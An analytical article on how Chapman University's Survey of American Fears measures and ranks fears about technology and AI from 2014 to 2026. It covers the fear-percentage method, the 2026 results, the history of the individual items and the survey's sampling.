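# Technology and AI in Chapman University's Survey of American Fears, 2014 to 2026

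## What the survey asks and how its ranking is made

The Chapman University Survey of American Fears is a poll of adults in the United States about what frightens them. Researchers at Chapman, a university in Orange, California, have run it almost every year since 2014. Respondents rate how afraid they are of each item on a long list, from corrupt officials to sharks. The researchers then publish a ranked list of the fears, and news coverage focuses on the top ten. In October 2026, two fears about artificial intelligence (AI) entered the top ten for the first time, at third and seventh, according to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026), a segment from a business program on US public radio. The meaning of a fear's rank depends on the wording of the question and on some simple arithmetic.

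### Origin, team and calendar

Christopher Bader, a sociologist at Chapman, began the project with a winter-term class. Chapman University's *What Scares You, America?* (2014) traces the study to words on that class's whiteboard, which Bader and two colleagues, Ed Day and Ann Gordon, developed into a national survey over ten months. The university released the first results on October 21, 2014. More than 1,500 people had taken part, and walking alone at night ranked first. Chapman University (2014) called the survey the first wave of a planned annual study, and each edition is still called a wave, from Wave 1 in 2014 to Wave 12 in 2026. Chapman University's *The Chapman Survey on American Fears* explains that the team phrased some Wave 1 questions in terms of fears and others in terms of concerns, so the first list is not fully comparable with later ones.

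The Earl Babbie Research Center and the Henley Social Sciences Research Laboratory, both in Chapman's Wilkinson College of Arts, Humanities, and Social Sciences, share the work on the survey. The survey's web page lists seven faculty researchers (Chapman University, 2025). Bader handles the top ten fears, Gordon studies responses to disasters, and others cover elections, the environment and political corruption. Students help write the questions and analyze the answers. Outside polling firms collect the data, and SSRS has done so since Wave 4 in 2017.

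The survey produces more than a ranked list of fears. *Survey of American Fears Methods Report* (Rapoport, Kline and Enterline, 2025), written at SSRS for Chapman, gives the survey's main objective as collecting annual data on Americans' "fears, worries and concerns", the personal characteristics associated with them, and how they relate to other attitudes and behavior. Respondents in 2025 therefore also answered questions about religion, voting, news habits, loneliness and conspiracy theories. Bader, Day, Gordon and Joseph Baker used five years of the data for *Fear Itself*, a book about how fear affects people and communities.

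The survey usually runs in spring, and the university publishes the results in the fall. Respondents completed the Wave 11 questionnaire between March 24 and April 8, 2025, and Chapman University's *What Americans Fear Most in 2025* (2025) appeared on October 21. However, Sheth (2019), in *America's Top Fears 2019*, dates the Wave 6 interviews to July. The team ran no survey in 2020 because of the Covid pandemic, then fielded Wave 7 early, in January 2021, to fill part of the gap. Waves 6 and 7 are therefore about eighteen months apart. Wave 8 returned to the spring.

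The other result is a delay of roughly half a year between when people answer the survey and when their answers make the news. The delay hardly matters for a fear of sharks, but it might for AI. David Brancaccio of Marketplace pointed out that the 2026 respondents had answered in the spring, before local opposition to the data centers that power AI had really hardened.

### One question and four answers

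Each fear on the questionnaire is an item, and the items of one wave together make up its item set. The 2025 item set had 67. Most of them follow the same opening words, "How afraid are you of the following?", and the respondent picks one of four answers:

- Very afraid
- Afraid
- Slightly afraid
- Not afraid

The question's opening words vary slightly by subject. For disasters and wars they are "How afraid are you of the following events?", and for crimes they refer to being the victim. Items on related subjects appear together in a grid, with a row for each item and a column for each answer. In 2025 the technology grid had five rows: AI replacing people in the workforce, technology the respondent does not understand, cyber-terrorism, corporate tracking of personal data, and government tracking of personal data. The survey software shuffled the rows so that no item always came first.

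Respondents get no definitions of the items or the answers, so each decides what counts as cyber-terrorism and where "slightly afraid" ends and "afraid" begins. The median respondent in 2025 finished in 12 minutes, according to Rapoport and colleagues, and the questionnaire had more than a hundred questions, which leaves a few seconds for each. The answers are therefore quick reactions to a short phrase rather than considered judgments about risk, though quick reactions may be what a survey of fear should collect.

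### From four answers to one percentage

The Chapman team ranks the items by fear percentage, which is the weighted share of respondents who choose one of the top two answers, "afraid" or "very afraid." If a group makes up a smaller share of the sample than of the adult population, each of its members counts as somewhat more than one person. Members of overrepresented groups count as somewhat less. The 2025 percentages are therefore estimates for all American adults, not just the 1,015 who answered.

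In the 2025 frequencies that Rapoport and colleagues published, for example, 24.3 percent of respondents were very afraid of cyber-terrorism, 31.5 percent were afraid, 28.9 percent were slightly afraid and 15.2 percent were not afraid. The published figure counts only the first two groups. It is 55.9 percent rather than 55.8 because the team added the shares before rounding.

The team does this for every item and ranks the items by result, from highest to lowest. In Chapman University's *The Complete List of Fears 2025* (2025), cyber-terrorism ranks fourth, below economic or financial collapse at 58.2 percent and above the death of loved ones at 55.3 percent. The table shows it with two other items from the same wave.

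| 2025, weighted percent | Cyber-terrorism | Not having enough money for the future | AI replacing people in the workforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very afraid | 24.3 | 33.2 | 23.9 |
| Afraid | 31.5 | 19.2 | 25.2 |
| Slightly afraid | 28.9 | 28.5 | 29.6 |
| Not afraid | 15.2 | 19.1 | 21.2 |
| Fear percentage | 55.9 | 52.4 | 49.2 |
| Rank among 67 items | 4 | 11 | 17 |

Four items, on unemployment, college debt, disability and paying the rent or mortgage, had a fifth option, "Doesn't apply to me". Their published percentages appear to leave out everyone who chose it, so they differ from the plain sum. For example, 32.3 percent of all respondents were afraid or very afraid of being unemployed, but the list gives 44.6 percent, which is (within rounding) the share among those to whom the question applied. Unemployment therefore ranked 27th, but would have ranked in the high forties by the plain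 sum. The technology items had no fifth option, so their percentages are plain sums.

The top-ten cut-off, meaning the fear percentage of the item in tenth place, was 52.7 in 2025, for government tracking of personal data. Not having enough money for the future was 0.3 points below the cut-off, and biological warfare was 0.4 points below. The gap between tenth and eleventh place was equivalent to three weighted respondents out of 1,015. Items just inside and just outside the top ten can therefore be practically equal, though only those inside get into the news.

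### What the sum hides

The ranking combines "afraid" and "very afraid" answers, but the split between them varies a good deal from item to item. In 2025, a third of respondents were very afraid of not having enough money, and a quarter were very afraid of cyber-terrorism. Cyber-terrorism still ranks higher, only because many more people chose "afraid" for it. Sorting the items by "very afraid" alone would move money from 11th place to 2nd, behind corrupt government officials. Cyber-terrorism would drop from 4th to about 20th, and AI in the workforce from 17th to about 24th.

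The fears could also be ranked by average score. If "very afraid" counts as three points, "afraid" as two, "slightly afraid" as one and "not afraid" as none, money scores 1.67 and cyber-terrorism 1.65, which makes them practically level. This method assumes that the steps between the answers are equal in size, and nobody knows whether they are. Chapman's rule is easy to understand, and the team has kept to it. Sheth defines the 2019 top ten in the same way, and so does Chapman University's *The Complete List of Fears, 2018* (2018). But the order of the fears depends partly on the choice of rule.

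The rule also means that the fear percentage rises when someone goes from "slightly afraid" to "afraid" between one wave and the next, but doesn't change when someone goes from "afraid" to "very afraid". A fear could therefore deepen considerably among the people who already have it without the ranked list showing the change.

A high fear percentage is also not evidence of great danger. The Chapman researchers stress this themselves, mostly using crime as their example. In the key findings from Chapman University (2025), Day notes that murder figures fell by 6 percent in 2022, 12 percent in 2023 and 15 percent in 2024, while fear of homicide rose in the survey. He attributes the rise to how people talk about crime, including election rhetoric. That explanation is plausible. The two trends alone do not prove it, but they do support the narrower point that fear and danger can move in opposite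 directions.

### What "top fear" means

Respondents rate each item separately, and the survey team then ranks the items by the percentage of people who fear them. A "top fear" is therefore the most widely shared fear, but it may not be anyone's strongest.

This difference can change the ranking. Suppose, hypothetically, that 50 people out of 100 are very afraid of losing a relative and also afraid, but less so, of a computer failure. Ten more are afraid only of the computer failure, and the remaining 40 fear neither. The computer failure ranks first, with a fear percentage of 60 against 50 for losing a relative. But 50 people fear losing a relative more and only ten fear the computer failure more, so the order would be reversed if they had to choose between the two.

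Press reports tend to misread the ranking. An AI item placed third in the 2026 list, ahead of a loved one's serious illness, and Tangermann (2026), in the Futurism article *Americans Are Officially More Scared of AI Than a Loved One Getting Cancer*, took this to mean that people are more scared of AI than of a relative's terminal diagnosis. The ranks show only that at least as many respondents called themselves afraid of the AI item as of the illness item, which mentions neither cancer nor a terminal diagnosis. Tangermann does advise caution about the exact ranking, and quotes the Chapman sociologist Ashley Wendell Kranjac, who warned that "the top 10 doesn't tell the full story". Brancaccio read the list as a set of priorities for anyone who wants to improve the world, but respondents report how afraid they are, not which problem they want tackled first.

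A fear's rank also depends on how common the other fears are, so it can change when the percentage of respondents who report that fear hardly changes. Chapman University's *What Scares You?* (2024) ranks biological warfare tenth, at 52.5 percent. A year later it ranked twelfth, at 52.3 percent. A rank can also stay the same while the percentage changes, as it did for corrupt government officials, which ranked first in 2019, 2024 and 2025 with 77.2, 65.2 and 69.1 percent.

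## What the 2026 edition found about AI

Chapman University released the Wave 12 results on October 20, 2026. Two of the top ten fears were about AI, with 51.9 percent of American adults afraid or very afraid of AI harming the political process and 49.7 percent of it harming the economy. The researchers surveyed 1,221 adults online in April, according to カラパイア's *アメリカ人が恐れるものトップ10、AIへの不安が初めてランクイン* (2026), an article on a Japanese news site.

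### The top ten

The table gives the 2026 top ten next to the 2025 figures, most of which appear in Chapman University's *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 11* (2025).

| Rank in 2026 | Fear | 2026, percent | 2025, percent (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Corrupt government officials | 61.1 | 69.1 (1) |
| 2 | US becoming involved in another world war | 58.0 | 55.3 (6) |
| 3 | AI harming the political process | 51.9 | new in 2026 |
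| 4 | People I love becoming seriously ill | 51.8 | 58.9 (2) |
| 5 (tie) | People I love dying | 50.6 | 55.3 (5) |
| 5 (tie) | Economic or financial collapse | 50.6 | 58.2 (3) |
| 7 | AI harming the economy | 49.7 | new in 2026 |
| 8 | Government tracking of personal data | 48.9 | 52.7 (10) |
| 9 | Biological warfare | 48.2 | 52.3 (12) |
| 10 | Terrorist attack | 47.3 | outside the top ten |

Corrupt officials ranked first for the eleventh wave in a row, according to Ayhan's *Yapay Zekâ Kaygısı Amerikalıların En Büyük Korkuları Arasına İlk Kez Girdi!*, a Turkish translation of a report from the science news site Phys.org. Their lead over second place was 3.1 points, down from 10.2 in 2025.

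The item on AI in the political process ranked third, 6.1 points behind the world war item, but all eight items from third to tenth place were within 4.6 points of each other. In a sample of this size, chance alone could move any one of these percentages by almost three points, even before allowing for weighting. A second survey in the same week could easily have put the eight in a different order. The 2.2-point gap between the two AI items is also weak evidence that Americans fear AI's effect on politics more than its effect on the economy.

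Tangermann's headline comparison between AI and a relative's illness depends on a gap of 0.1 points, or about one respondent out of 1,221. The comparison also holds for only one of the two AI items, since AI harming the economy ranked below both the illness and the death of loved ones. カラパイア describes the AI fears as roughly level with those two family fears, which is closer to the figures.

Four items entered the top ten in 2026: biological warfare, terrorist attacks and the two AI items. They replaced cyber-terrorism, pollution of drinking water, Russia using nuclear weapons, and pollution of oceans, rivers and lakes. The four replaced items each had a fear percentage above 53 in 2025.

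The percentage needed to make the top ten also fell, from 52.7 percent in 2025 to 47.3 percent in 2026. Neither AI item's 2026 percentage would have been high enough for the 2025 list. But the items might still have made that list if Chapman had asked about them in 2025, since most of the fears in the table were more common that year and the AI fears may have been too.

### The five AI items

Ayhan and Madata.GR's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη στους δέκα μεγαλύτερους φόβους των Αμερικανών για πρώτη φορά* (2026), a Greek news article, both report that the researchers added separate questions about AI fears for the first time in 2026. Chapman had already asked about AI replacing people in the workforce, which 49.2 percent feared in 2025. The new questions covered separate harms from AI to the political process, the economy, the environment and personal relationships. When Kimberly Adams of Marketplace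 asked whether AI was climbing the ranks, Brancaccio said that it was, but the new questions have no earlier rankings for comparison.

Marketplace quotes the two top-ten items as AI "harming the political process" and AI "hurting the economy". It paraphrases the other three and gives their approximate ranks without percentages:

- AI hurting the environment came just behind high medical bills, which ranked 18th, so it was at about 19th.
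- AI replacing humans at work was in the top 25, so it ranked somewhere from 20th to 25th.
- AI harming personal relationships was in the same range.

The tenth-ranked fear stood at 47.3 percent, so none of the three can have been higher. The workforce item must therefore have fallen by at least 1.9 points since 2025.

Marketplace summed up the survey by saying that Americans fear AI more than climate change. That is true of the two AI items in the top ten, but the items on the workforce and relationships ranked just behind climate change. All five AI items were in the top 25. The 2025 list had 67 items, so if the 2026 list was about as long, all five were well inside the top half.

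The items are short, so respondents can interpret them in different ways. Someone who fears that AI will harm the political process might be thinking of fake videos of candidates or of lobbying by AI companies. カラパイア describes realistic fake images and the spread of false information as risks of AI, but does not present them as the respondents' reasons. The economy item could likewise cover mass unemployment, a stock market crash or higher electricity prices.

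These five items cover fairly ordinary harms, to institutions, jobs, nature and relationships. None is about people losing control of AI or about human extinction, so respondents who feared those outcomes had no obvious way to say so among the five. Futurism nevertheless illustrated Tangermann's article with the silhouette of a robot carrying guns, and Adams joked on air about AI destroying the world.

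Each new item also combines AI with something that many people already worry about. Corrupt officials have topped the list for eleven waves, so many Americans are uneasy about politics regardless of AI. Economic or financial collapse, at 50.6 percent, was within a point of AI harming the economy. Many of the same people may have reported both fears, seeing AI as one more threat to an economy they already fear for, but confirming that overlap would require individual answers as well as the totals. The lower rank of the relationships item is consistent with the AI items reflecting existing worries, but a simpler explanation is that people expect AI to do less damage to relationships.

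### Hope and fear about new technologies

The ranked items have no hopeful answer. Someone who expects AI to cure diseases and also to corrupt elections can report only the fear. Wave 12 included another group of questions, about emerging technologies, that covered hope as well. Marketplace reports which way opinion leaned on five of them:

| More hopeful than afraid | More afraid than hopeful |
|---|---|
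| New ways to produce clean energy | Companies using technology to monitor employees |
| Medical advances to help people live longer | Genetically engineering babies |
| | People having romantic relationships with AI |

The survey answers can't show that Americans are hopeful about AI in medicine, although they may well be. Ayhan describes the questions as being about emerging technologies, and Brancaccio was answering a question about hope for technology more generally. Of the five subjects, only romance is plainly about AI. Madata.GR therefore seems to go too far when it presents clean energy and medicine as uses of AI that Americans view with optimism.

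These results count against the idea that the AI fears are part of a general dislike of new technology, because the same sample leaned toward hope on some technologies and toward fear on others. But the hopeful subjects were tied to goals that few people object to, such as clean energy or a longer life, and a respondent could be hopeful about either without trusting the technology that is supposed to deliver it. Monitoring employees has no comparable benefit for the employees. Part of the contrast is probably about the goals rather than the technologies.

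Marketplace also doesn't report the size of the difference, so "more hopeful than afraid" could describe a narrow lead or a very large one.

The romance question is the closest to the ranked AI items, which included AI harming personal relationships. People leaned toward fear on the romance question, and AI harming relationships made the top 25. The two worries differ, since a person may find a love affair with a chatbot disturbing and still think that AI poses little danger to ordinary friendships and marriages.

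### How the researchers read the results

In a statement that Tangermann quotes, Bader concluded that Americans' worries about AI extend beyond their own jobs to the political system and the economy. Seth Benzell, who teaches business and economics at Chapman, similarly said that fears about AI are much broader than automation and job losses, according to Madata.GR. Brancaccio told listeners that the worry was about systemic effects, not robots taking jobs.

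The ranks support Bader's version, at least for politics. AI harming the political process was at least 4.6 points ahead of the workforce item, a lead not easily explained by chance. AI harming the economy was at least 2.4 points ahead, but that lead is less certain unless the workforce item was well below the cut-off. Brancaccio's version is harder to defend, because job loss is one of the most obvious ways AI could harm an economy. A respondent worried mainly about work could have chosen "very afraid" for both items, so the economy item may reflect a good deal of the fear about jobs that he set aside.

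Bader expects concern about AI to remain a significant part of the national conversation in the coming years. According to カラパイア, Benzell thinks that fear may decline as more people use AI, because regular users were less afraid than people who never use it. The research team says it cannot tell whether using AI made regular users less afraid. Both forecasts could come true, since people can keep arguing about AI even if they fear it less. If Chapman repeats the four new items in 2027, it will have its first direct measure of whether those fears are growing.

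On the war items, Bader suggested that the recent conflict with Iran had affected Americans' fears. In Ayhan's translation, he says that fear of another world war rose markedly, and that increased fear of biological warfare and terrorism may reflect the same general uncertainty. Fear of another world war rose from 55.3 to 58.0 percent, a difference that could be chance with two samples of this size. But it was the only item in the table with figures for both years that rose, while the others fell by about four to eight points. A war in the news seems a reasonable explanation for why it didn't fall too.

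The Iran explanation works less well for biological warfare, which rose from twelfth to ninth place even though the share of respondents who were afraid of it fell from 52.3 to 48.2 percent in a year.

Ashley Kranjac warned that the top ten is not the full story. She added that many fears went up in 2026 but that "there are a lot of fears that are also actually lower". Tangermann gives air pollution and terrorist attacks as examples of the lower ones, although terrorist attacks were new to the top ten that year.

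## The technology questions in each edition from 2014 to 2025

Fears about hacking and the collection of personal data ranked near the top of Chapman's list eleven years before fears about AI did. They made up three of the top five fears in 2015. The survey also asked about robots and AI that year, but far fewer people feared them. In 2016 the team dropped every question that named robots or AI, and AI seems not to have returned to the questionnaire until 2023 or 2024.

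### The record, wave by wave

The percentages in the table come from the complete lists that Chapman publishes with its results. The lists for 2018, 2019 and 2025 were mentioned earlier. The others are *America's Top Fears 2015*, *America's Top Fears 2016*, *Complete List of Fears (2022)* and *The Complete List of Fears 2024*, each published in the year given in its title.

The exact wording is harder to establish because the lists sometimes shorten the questions. The table below matches the questionnaire wording for 2016, 2022, 2024 and 2025, and uses the labels from the lists for 2015, 2018 and 2019. The 2016 questions come from *National Survey of Fear* (2016), a codebook by GfK, the polling firm that ran the first three waves. Chapman University's *American Fears Survey Methodology Report 2022* (2022) contains the 2022 questions, and Rapoport and colleagues reproduce those for 2024 and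 2025.

Each cell gives the fear percentage, with the rank in parentheses. Tied items share the higher rank. A dash marks a missing figure, though the team may still have asked the question.

| Wave | Cyber-terrorism | Corporate tracking of personal data | Government tracking of personal data | Robots, computers or AI, with the wording of each item | Technology that I don't understand | Items in the list |
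|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2014) | — | — | — | — | — | — |
| 2 (2015) | 44.8 (2) | 44.6 (3) | 41.4 (5) | Robots replacing workforce: 28.9 (25); Trusting artificial intelligence to do work: 25.8 (34); Robots: 23.9 (38); Artificial intelligence: 22.2 (40) | 19.0 (50) | 88 |
| 3 (2016) | 30.7 (19) | 28.7 (24) | 33.1 (14) | Computers replacing people in the workforce: 16.6 (67) | 15.7 (68) | 79 |
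| 4 (2017) | not in top ten | not in top ten | not in top ten | Wording —; not in top ten | not in top ten | — |
| 5 (2018) | 52.5 (11) | 46.3 (17) | 46.0 (18) | Computers replacing people in the workforce: 30.7 (48) | 17.8 (76) | 95 |
| 6 (2019) | 59.2 (7) | 52.4 (13) | 50.0 (17) | Computers replacing people in the workforce: 36.8 (40) | 21.7 (72) | 88 |
| 7 (2021) | — | — | — | — | — | — |
| 8 (2022) | 49.3 (12) | 47.6 (14) | — (below 15) | Computers replacing people in the workforce: — (below 15) | — (below 15) | — |
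| 9 (2023) | — | — | — | — | — | — |
| 10 (2024) | 58.3 (3) | 48.8 (17) | 47.9 (20) | Artificial Intelligence (AI) replacing people in the workforce: 46.8 (24) | 22.2 (69) | 85 |
| 11 (2025) | 55.9 (4) | 50.7 (13) | 52.7 (10) | Artificial Intelligence (AI) replacing people in the workforce: 49.2 (17) | 25.9 (57) | 67 |

Some of the missing figures have a known upper limit. Sheth's list of the top ten fears for 2017 includes no technology item, and the tenth, air pollution, was at 44.9 percent, so no technology fear was higher than that. In 2022, the three items without figures ranked below corporate tracking, so none exceeded 47.6 percent.

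Waves 3, 5, 6 and 8 had the same five technology items, so Waves 4 and 7 probably had them too. Wave 9's items are harder to guess, because it came between the last known use of "computers" and the first known use of "AI". The missing figures could in principle be recovered from the Association of Religion Data Archives, a public archive that, according to Chapman University, receives the complete data sets on a rolling basis.

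A few other items involve technology, but Chapman has not grouped them with these. It classed government use of drones within the US as a fear about government. That fear stood at 20.4 percent in 2015, 32.3 percent in 2018 and 31.2 percent in 2025. The 2018 list also included being fooled by "fake" news, at 17.5 percent. Of the early items, this is probably the most similar to the 2026 item on AI harming the political process, but it covers only respondents' fear of being fooled themselves, and many people may expect false news to fool others instead.

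### Why Wave 1 stands apart

Unlike later waves, Wave 1 mixed questions about fears with questions about concerns.

The best-known technology result of 2014 may have come from a question about concern rather than fear. *New poll reveals what Americans fear most* (2014) ranks "safety on the internet" third, behind walking alone at night and identity theft. People can be concerned about safety on the internet, but the phrase makes little sense as an answer to "How afraid are you of the following?" The result shows that online security was already a leading worry in 2014, but it cannot serve as the first point in a series on cyber-terrorism or data tracking.

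The same release sorts the results into personal fears, crime, natural disasters and "fear factors". A separate technology category first appeared in 2015. This doesn't establish whether Wave 1 had a question about robots or AI lower down its list.

### Data tracking and cyber-terrorism

Cyber-terrorism, corporate tracking and government tracking ranked second, third and fifth in 2015. Fewer than half of respondents feared each one, but 36.9 percent was enough to make the top ten. In Chapman University's *What do Americans fear* (2015), Bader said that the top fears were mostly about economic and "big brother" issues. He added that "people often fear what they cannot control", and named technology as an example.

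The headline of Brookings' *Terrifying technology tops list of American fears* (2015) slightly overstated the results, since corrupt officials ranked first by more than 13 points. Chapman also grouped its items into ten "domains" and averaged the answers in each, from 1 for "not afraid" to 4 for "very afraid". Technology scored 2.07, behind man-made disasters at 2.15.

The "terrifying technology" of 2015 was mostly surveillance and hacking. Of the items in the domain average, the three on cyber-terrorism and tracking had an average fear percentage of 43.6, while the four on robots and AI averaged 25.2.

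Nextgov's *Americans Are More Afraid of Robots Than Death* (2015) suggested that the hacks of Sony and of Ashley Madison, a dating site for people seeking affairs, had made people more worried about their data. The Sony hack, in late 2014, may have influenced the survey's results, but the Ashley Madison hack became public in July 2015, and respondents had answered in April. Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about government surveillance, which Brookings mentions, may also have influenced the results. Brookings also mentions a 2014 Pew Research Center survey in which 91 percent of adults agreed that consumers had lost control over how companies collect and use their information, which suggests that the worry was already widespread before Chapman asked about it.

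In 2016 all three fears dropped out of the top ten. Fear of corporate tracking fell by 15.9 points, cyber-terrorism by 14.1 and government tracking by 8.3, although their labels barely changed. GfK conducted both waves, so a change of polling firm can't be the reason. Fear of related crimes fell much less, from 39.6 to 37.1 percent for identity theft and from 36.9 to 35.5 percent for credit card fraud. The drop has no clear cause, and it makes 2016 a poor starting point for any claim about rising fear of technology.

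By 2018 the three fears were back above their 2015 percentages, but so were many others, and the top-ten cut-off had risen to 52.9 percent. Cyber-terrorism missed the list by 0.4 points. It ranked seventh in 2019, having ranked second in 2015. Sheth mistakenly describes the 2019 result as its first time in the top ten, possibly because Sheth's comparison of top tens begins with 2016.

Cyber-terrorism was outside the top ten again in 2022, then ranked third in 2024 and fourth in 2025. Its percentage was lower in 2025 than in 2019, when it ranked seventh. Government tracking also made the top ten in 2025, up from 20th in 2024, though its percentage rose by only 4.8 points.

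The ranking of the two tracking items also changed more than once. More people feared corporate tracking than government tracking in 2015, 2018, 2019 and 2024, though the lead was 0.3 points in 2018. Government tracking was ahead in 2016 and 2025. The gap never exceeded five points in the waves with figures for both. Apparently, either respondents distinguish only weakly between companies and governments that collect their data, or most people who fear one also fear the other.

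### Robots, then computers, then AI

The 2015 survey had four items on robots and AI, more than any later edition before 2026. About 29 percent of respondents feared robots replacing the workforce, 26 percent feared trusting AI to do work, 24 percent feared robots and 22 percent feared AI. The two items that only named a technology scored lowest, with "artificial intelligence" 6.7 points below "robots replacing workforce".

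Those four items already covered different worries. One person might doubt that AI can do a job properly without expecting it to put anyone out of work, while another might expect job losses because AI does the job well. An item such as "robots" doesn't specify a harm, so respondents had to imagine one, and in 2015 they may have thought more of robots in films than of those used in factories.

None of the four technology fears came close to the top ten. More people feared reptiles, at 33.0 percent, than robots taking over the workforce. But all four ranked above dying, at 21.9 percent, and Nextgov used this for its headline, much as Tangermann did with AI and a relative's illness in 2026. The comparison has the same weakness, since "artificial intelligence" was only 0.3 percentage points above dying.

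In 2016 the team removed all four items and asked instead about "computers replacing people in the workforce". Chapman University still described the technology domain that year as covering "artificial intelligence, robots, cyber-terrorism", but none of the 79 items in the list mentions AI or robots, so the survey did not measure fear of AI in 2016. The team probably reused the 2015 description, which has exactly the same wording.

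Only 16.6 percent feared computers replacing people, compared with 28.9 percent who feared robots doing so a year earlier. The item ranked 67th of 79, just below needles. Computers had been in offices for decades, so the word "computers" may well have sounded less threatening than "robots". But fears about data also fell sharply that year, though their names barely changed, so the wording probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

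The "computers" wording stayed in use until at least 2022. The fear percentage rose to 30.7 in 2018 and 36.8 in 2019, more than double the 2016 figure. Part of that increase coincided with the switch from GfK to SSRS in 2017 and with a general rise in the percentages, but the firm did not change between 2018 and 2019. Fear of machines taking over work was increasing before the question mentioned AI and before most Americans had used a chatbot.

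The wording changed to "Artificial Intelligence (AI) replacing people in the workforce" between the spring of 2022 and March 2024. The change was probably prompted by AI becoming a household subject after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, although Rapoport and colleagues record the new wording without explaining it. The rest of the item and the four items around it stayed the same.

Between 2019 and 2024 the workforce item rose by 10.0 points, while cyber-terrorism, corporate tracking and government tracking all fell slightly and fear of technology that people don't understand rose by half a point, so something specific to the workforce item must have pushed it up. Worry about automation may have grown, and the new wording, which replaced a familiar word with an alarming one, may have raised the figure. Both probably contributed. The 2022 percentage would help separate the two effects,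 because it was the last known result under the old wording.

The distance from the top-ten cut-off is another way to follow the item, since it allows for years when most fears were high:

- Robots in 2015 were 8.0 points below the cut-off.
- Computers were 18.9 points below it in 2016, 22.2 in 2018 and 18.9 again in 2019.
- AI was 5.7 points below it in 2024 and 3.5 in 2025.

By this measure, the 2015 robot item was closer to the 2024 AI item than to the computer item that directly replaced it. Fear of machines taking people's work ranked much higher in all three waves whose item mentioned robots or AI than in the waves between them whose item mentioned computers, which is a good reason not to treat all the waves as a single trend.

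In 2024, the fear of AI replacing people at work ranked 24th, but 24.8 percent of respondents were very afraid of it, almost the same as the 25.0 percent who were very afraid of cyber-terrorism. Cyber-terrorism ranked 21 places higher because another 33.3 percent were "afraid" of it, compared with 21.9 percent for AI replacing people at work.

The total rose to 49.2 percent in 2025 because the share who were "afraid" of AI replacing people grew from 21.9 to 25.2 percent. The share who were "very afraid" fell from 24.8 to 23.9 percent. Changes this small could be chance, and they give no evidence that people who already had this fear were becoming more afraid.

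The phrase "people in the workforce" also means that the item does not measure fear for one's own job. A retired teacher can be very afraid of what AI will do to younger workers. In 2024, the question about being unemployed did not apply to three in ten respondents, all of whom could still answer the AI item. Among the rest, about 43 percent were afraid of being unemployed, compared with 46.8 percent for the AI item. Some of the people worried about AI at work were therefore probably worried for others or for the economy as a whole. This complicates the idea, common in coverage of the 2026 results, that people had only just moved on from fearing for their own jobs.

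### Technology that people don't understand

One technology item, fear of technology that respondents don't understand, has kept the same meaning since 2015. The share afraid was 19.0 percent that year, fell to 15.7 percent in 2016, and then rose in every later wave for which there is a figure, reaching 22.2 percent in 2024 and 25.9 percent in 2025. This fear has never ranked higher than 50th.

Chapman University lists the 2024 figure as 22.2 percent, but the frequencies from Rapoport and colleagues show 7.3 percent very afraid and 14.7 percent afraid, which add up to 22.0 percent. Skipped answers can't explain the difference, since there were none for this item. Two neighboring items are also listed at 22.2 percent, and someone may have copied the figure from one of them. The rise from 2024 to 2025 is 3.7 points using the listed figure and 3.9 using the frequencies.

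Between 2016 and 2025, Americans became much more afraid of computers replacing people in the workforce, but only somewhat more afraid of technology they don't understand. In 2016 the two fears were nearly equal, at 16.6 and 15.7 percent. The gap was 12.9 points in 2018, 15.1 in 2019, 24.6 in 2024 and 23.3 in 2025. If Americans feared AI mainly because it was new and baffling, the two fears should have risen together.

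The comparison has limits because respondents must admit to a weakness to say they fear "technology that I don't understand," and some won't. The item also covers anything a respondent finds confusing, from a new phone to a neural network. In 2024 another 36.1 percent were slightly afraid of such technology, so most respondents reported at least some unease. But very few said they were "very afraid" of it, and more than three times as many said that about AI replacing people.

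### A blank cell in Chapman's own comparison

Chapman University's *Chapman Survey of American Fears Wave 10 (2024) and Wave 11 (2025)* (2025), a table published with the 2025 results, compares the fear percentages from the two waves. For AI replacing people in the workforce, the 2024 cell is empty and the change is marked "N/A", so a reader would naturally conclude that the question was new in 2025.

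The item ranked 24th in the 2024 list, at 46.8 percent, and Rapoport and colleagues reproduce the question and its frequencies in that year's methods report. The wording, capitalization and surrounding grid are the same in both questionnaires, so nothing about the question explains why the table omits the comparison. The missing entry should be a rise of 2.4 points.

The table marks five items "N/A". Only three of them, on homeless people, homeless encampments and becoming disabled, were new in 2025. The other two are the AI item and the collapse of the electrical grid, which 48.8 percent feared in 2024 and 47.1 percent in 2025.

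An oversight is the most likely explanation for the AI and grid omissions. The AI item is labeled "AI Replacing People in the Workforce" in the 2024 list but begins with "Artificial Intelligence (AI)" in the 2025 list, so someone matching the lists by name or alphabetical order could easily have missed it. The grid item has the same label in both lists, so a label change can't explain its omission. Nothing suggests that the team meant to withhold the AI figure, which it had already published.

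The table's two largest increases, 20.9 points for college debt and 14.5 for unemployment, come mostly from a change in calculation. The 2024 percentages for those items include all respondents, while the 2025 percentages leave out people who answered "Doesn't apply to me".

With the missing figure restored, the AI workforce item shows a modest rise between the two waves, the third largest among the five technology items. Fear of government tracking rose by 4.8 points, fear of technology that people don't understand by 3.7, and fear of corporate tracking by 1.9, while fear of cyber-terrorism fell by 2.4. By spring 2026, the AI workforce item was back at 47.3 percent or lower, close to its level in the year the table left blank.

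## Who was sampled and how that changed

Chapman draws a new sample for every wave, so the percentage of people reporting a fear can change because Americans changed their minds or because a different mix of Americans answered. Two polling firms have supplied the respondents since 2014, and one, SSRS, has also changed how it finds them. Sampling matters more for technology than for most subjects because respondents answer the survey online.

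### How SSRS found 1,015 people in 2025

SSRS draws Chapman's respondents from a probability-based panel, a standing group of survey takers the firm recruited by random selection. Anyone can join a volunteer panel, by contrast, so nobody can say what population its members represent.

According to Rapoport and colleagues, a sampling company picks addresses at random from the US Postal Service's file of all known addresses, leaving out known businesses, and SSRS recruits one adult per address. SSRS also calls randomly chosen prepaid cell phone numbers. These calls presumably reach people whom an address list tends to miss, such as those who move often.

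For Wave 11, SSRS emailed invitations to 1,999 adult members who take surveys in English. It sent up to four reminders and paid those who finished with an electronic gift card. SSRS removed six of the 1,021 people who finished after quality checks for people who ignored an instruction planted in a list, claimed nearly impossible experiences, skipped many questions, rushed, or gave the same answer to every item in a grid. That left 1,015 people, a completion rate of 51 percent.

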